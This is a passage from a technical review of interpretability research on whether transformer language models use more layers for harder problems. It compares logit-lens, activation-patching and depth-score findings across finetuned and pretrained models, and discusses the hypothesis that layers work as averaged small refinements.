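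The lens and patching give different results for the LoRA models, possibly because the lens can decode an answer only after the model has converted it into words. If a model works out an easy answer by layer 15 and a hard one by layer 20, but converts both into family words only at layer 24, the lens will decode both at layer 24. LoRA barely changed the layer at which family words become readable, while full finetuning moved it much earlier, especially in larger models. Equal decoding depths in the LoRA models therefore don't show that easy and hard stories took the same number of layers.

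#### Why full finetuning fails on longer chains

Curth and colleagues suggest that a fully finetuned model may use all its layers for the chain lengths it was trained on and have none left for longer ones. This is plausible if the model follows the chain one relation at a time. However, a network could combine neighbouring relations in pairs, much as in k-hop induction. Each round roughly halves the chain, so chains of 10 and 15 relations both take four rounds. A model working this way wouldn't need more layers for the longer stories.

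Full finetuning also destroyed the models' general language ability, so they may have failed because they had adapted too closely to the training stories. Comparing models of different depths could help distinguish between the explanations. If the models fail because they have too few layers, the 48-layer GPT-2 XL should handle longer chains than the 12-layer GPT-2 after the same training.

The LoRA models' success doesn't show that they follow the longer chains step by step either. No story spans more than three generations, so longer stories contain more siblings and, as Curth and colleagues note, may allow shortcuts.

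#### Finetuning compared with training from scratch

Csordás and colleagues found a much weaker effect of finetuning. They trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps. In individual examples, the later layers became more important only for the last one or two tokens before the answer, though the change had at first seemed much larger. The model still used the numbers for different steps in parallel.

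Csordás and colleagues trained smaller models on arithmetic from scratch, and these did use more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses layers, particularly when the model learned to predict only the answers. The result is tentative because they based it on four problems that they inspected by hand. Still, it suggests that a standard transformer can learn to adjust how many layers it uses, and that ordinary pretraining on text may make this less likely.

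Other changes in training also affect how models use their layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studied 1.7-billion-parameter models that gained layers during training. These models had higher depth scores on MATH and MQuAKE than a conventionally trained model, so their later layers mattered more. But this doesn't show that the scores rise as tasks get harder.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

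Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and still disagreed, so the choice of models can't fully explain why. Csordás and colleagues found that difficulty had no effect on their depth score for this model, but Curth and colleagues could read its answers to easier family stories at earlier layers.

One difference is whether the model can spread its work over several tokens. When a model writes out a solution, each new token gets another pass through all the layers. To work out $(3 + 4) \times 5 - 6$, it can write 7, then 35, then 29. A longer problem takes more tokens, but each may need only one operation, so harder mathematics doesn't have to increase the number of layers used per token. In the family stories, the answer is a single token, so the model can't write down intermediate relations.

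Averaging over a long answer also mixes very different tokens. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) show this for the 36-layer model GPT-OSS-120B as it answered a science question. The model's predictions for words such as "and" and "is" often settled at early layers, while its predictions for numbers after an equals sign and for the final answer settled at late layers. When the answer "13" appeared again, the prediction settled at earlier layers than the first time.

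One study calls a token "deep-thinking" if the model's prediction for it first comes close to the final prediction in roughly the last 15% of layers. Across eight model variants and four benchmarks, answers with a larger share of these tokens tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69. This correlation doesn't show that harder questions use more depth. Accuracy is normally lower on harder questions, so if those questions had more deep-thinking tokens, differences in difficulty alone would tend to make the correlation negative.

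The studies also mean different things by "harder". A competition mathematics problem may be hard because it takes an unusual idea, which doesn't imply that each token needs a longer chain of operations. The number of relations in a family story is a closer measure of the number of steps needed. But if the model combines relations in pairs, four relations take only one more round than two. The depth score could easily miss that extra round with questions of up to four facts and 20 examples per level.

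A model can also change which layers it relies on for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied Maia-3, a chess model that takes a player's skill rating as an input. With the model's weights fixed, raising the rating from 700 to 2,500 moved the average position of the important attention heads 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, but the size of this shift didn't follow the difficulty of the puzzles. The shift may instead depend on the kind of answer the model has to produce.

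#### Different measures on the same stories

Curth and colleagues also applied two of the earlier studies' measures, the size and direction of each layer's update, to their own stories. The results for pretrained models were mixed. Where the direction of the updates differed, layers usually seemed to add more new information for the shorter chains, except in GPT-2 and Pythia. After finetuning, layers added more new information for the longer chains in almost all models. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the measures, because it remains even when the stories and models are the same.

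The depth score has two other limitations. It measures only effects on later tokens, so it can miss extra work done entirely at the position that gives the answer. It is also an average layer number, so it can stay the same when a harder problem uses more layers. For example, if an easy problem relies equally on layers 31 to 50 and a hard one relies equally on layers 21 to 60, the hard problem uses twice as many layers, but both have a depth score of 40.5.

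### Does an earlier start mean that more layers are used?

An earlier start means that more layers are used only if the work doesn't also finish earlier. The following invented cases assume a 32-layer model:

| Story | Information leaves the changed word at layer | Information has reached the last position by layer | Layers between | Layers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
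| Long, with an earlier start and finish | 9 | 17 | 8 | 15 |
| Long, with only an earlier start | 9 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Long, with an earlier start and later finish | 9 | 23 | 14 | 9 |

The pretrained models' average results on the sibling stories are closest to the case where the information both starts and finishes arriving earlier. Its arrival spans about as many layers, but more layers remain afterwards. Curth and colleagues suggest that the model may use these to refine its answer. The patching results don't show whether it does, because the remaining layers might change very little.

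In the stories with more varied relations, information left the changed word earlier but didn't begin to arrive earlier, so the interval between departure and arrival is, if anything, longer. This looks more like the case where only the start moves. The result's failure to carry over therefore isn't evidence against the use of more layers in general.

The finetuned models provide the clearest evidence. With both LoRA and full finetuning, longer chains made the models start combining information in earlier layers and finish in later ones. A depth score could miss this change because the middle of that range might stay in the same place.

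But longer stories also contain more words, which could explain the earlier start. When more words follow the changed relation, more positions can copy its information in the early layers. Restoring only the original word then recovers less of the old answer, even if the model isn't following a longer chain. Curth and colleagues left out the irrelevant facts that the story generator can add. Padding two-relation stories with these facts to the length of ten-relation stories would show whether the earlier start depends on the number of relations or the amount of text.

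### Does early readability matter if the answers are often wrong?

Early readability is harder to interpret when a model often gets the hard stories wrong. Suppose accuracy under the lens follows the same relative curve for easy and hard stories, but the model eventually gets 80% of the easy ones right and only 20% of the hard ones:

| Layer | Share of final accuracy reached | Easy stories correct | Hard stories correct |
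|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 22 | 30% | 24% | 6% |
| 24 | 60% | 48% | 12% |
| 26 | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The first layer with at least 10% accuracy would be layer 22 for the easy stories and layer 24 for the hard ones, even though accuracy rises at the same layers in both cases relative to its final value. A fairer comparison would include only stories that the model answers correctly, or divide each accuracy curve by its final value.

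This can't fully explain Curth and colleagues' result. In the four models with the shift, the total probability of family words also began to rise earlier for easier stories, whether or not the answer was right. But that rise shows only that the model had started to predict some family word, not that it had found the correct one. The patching tests also included stories the model answered wrongly, so they show when information about the changed word affected the prediction, not whether the model combined the relations correctly.

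Restricting a test to correct answers creates a different problem, because the hard questions that a model gets right may be unusual. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, the sample consisted of MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly, and for which they also knew every individual fact. To find out what an activation contained, the researchers inserted it into another prompt and let the model generate text. They recorded the earliest layer at which this text included the final answer:

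| Facts in the chain | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 9.5 |

In Llama 3, the final answer became readable in earlier layers as the chain of facts grew. With four facts, it was readable at the last position in an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer was at the position of the question's subject. The researchers suggest that early layers recall many facts associated with the words in the question, including the final answer, and that later layers select among them. The final answer may also be easier to guess in the long questions that the model gets right. In either case, a readable answer at layer 4 doesn't mean that the model completed four steps in four layers.

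*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searched for sequences of layers, with some skipped or repeated, that led a pretrained model to the right answer. Short sequences were often enough for simple questions. Harder questions more often needed an unusual sequence, and accuracy improved as more layers ran. This fits the idea that difficult questions benefit from more computation. But the sequences don't show what the model does in an ordinary run, and a search through many of them may find some that give the right answer by luck.

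### Layers as similar small refinements

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation for why many models show so little adaptation. They contrast three ways in which a network could use its layers:

- **Compositional assembly:** each layer builds on earlier results to produce something more abstract.
- **Procedural assembly:** the layers follow a smooth process in small steps.
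- **Ensemble averaging:** many layers make similar, imperfect attempts at the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

Under compositional assembly, simple inputs should stop changing early while complex ones keep changing in deeper layers. To test this, the researchers measured the angle by which each layer of Pythia-410m turned the residual stream on ordinary web text. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all made updates of roughly the same size. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, but they were mostly the first tokens of documents, so they probably didn't stop because they were simple.

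Deeper models made smaller updates in each middle layer. This fits an earlier result from Csordás and colleagues, who trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers.

#### Why averaging would reduce errors slowly

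Suppose each of $L$ layers attempts the same transformation, with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$. The average of their attempts has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

Near the best possible prediction, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) grows with the square of the error. The loss caused by limited depth should therefore fall in proportion to $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, so doubling the layers would halve it. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of language models and found that this loss fell as $L^{-1.2 \pm 0.3}$.

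They trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher, in order to separate averaging from procedural assembly. When the teacher's layers were all different, the exponent was about 1, as averaging predicts. When the layers were identical, which made the teacher follow a smooth process, the exponent approached 3 after enough training.

The evidence for averaging is indirect. Neighbouring layers in language models made nearly perpendicular updates, which rules out a smooth process but would also be expected if the layers did different jobs. The size of an update doesn't show what the update does. A test on ordinary text could also miss special behaviour on the rare tokens that need several steps of reasoning, since the researchers' analysis concerns most tokens.

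#### What averaging predicts for harder problems

If averaging were the full explanation, models wouldn't have a separate set of layers for hard problems, but hard answers could still become readable later. Imagine a 24-layer network in which the correct answer starts 3 points behind. On an easy question, every layer improves its position by 0.5 points, and it moves ahead after layer 7. On a hard question, every layer improves its position by 0.2 points, and it moves ahead after layer 16. The decoding depths differ by nine layers, although every layer contributes in both cases.

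*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studied transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Their predictions settled later on harder tasks, with difficulty defined by the model's final accuracy. Near-ties could also explain this result, because even a small update can reverse the order of two nearly tied answers. A late change therefore doesn't require a special computation in a late layer.

In the 24-layer example, the model can also lose fewer layers before it gets the hard question wrong. Removing any ten leaves the answer to the easy question 4 points ahead but puts the answer to the hard question 0.2 points behind. Averaging can therefore make a harder problem depend on more layers without making it depend on particular ones. If the hard problem instead needed a sequence of steps, it should matter which layers are removed.

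Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues also allow for a mixture, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging takes place within each group. As an example, they gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". After corrupting the landmark's name, they restored one activation at a time. The activations that helped most fell into two groups, one in earlier layers at the landmark's name and one in later layers at the end of the prompt.

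Under this mixed account, a hard problem might rely on a group of layers that an easy problem doesn't need. Removing one layer from that group would have little effect on the model's performance on either problem, because the other layers in the group do similar work, but removing the whole group would hurt performance only on the hard one. The three studies of difficulty didn't remove whole groups, so their results don't show whether harder problems use an additional group or just depend more heavily on the same layers.
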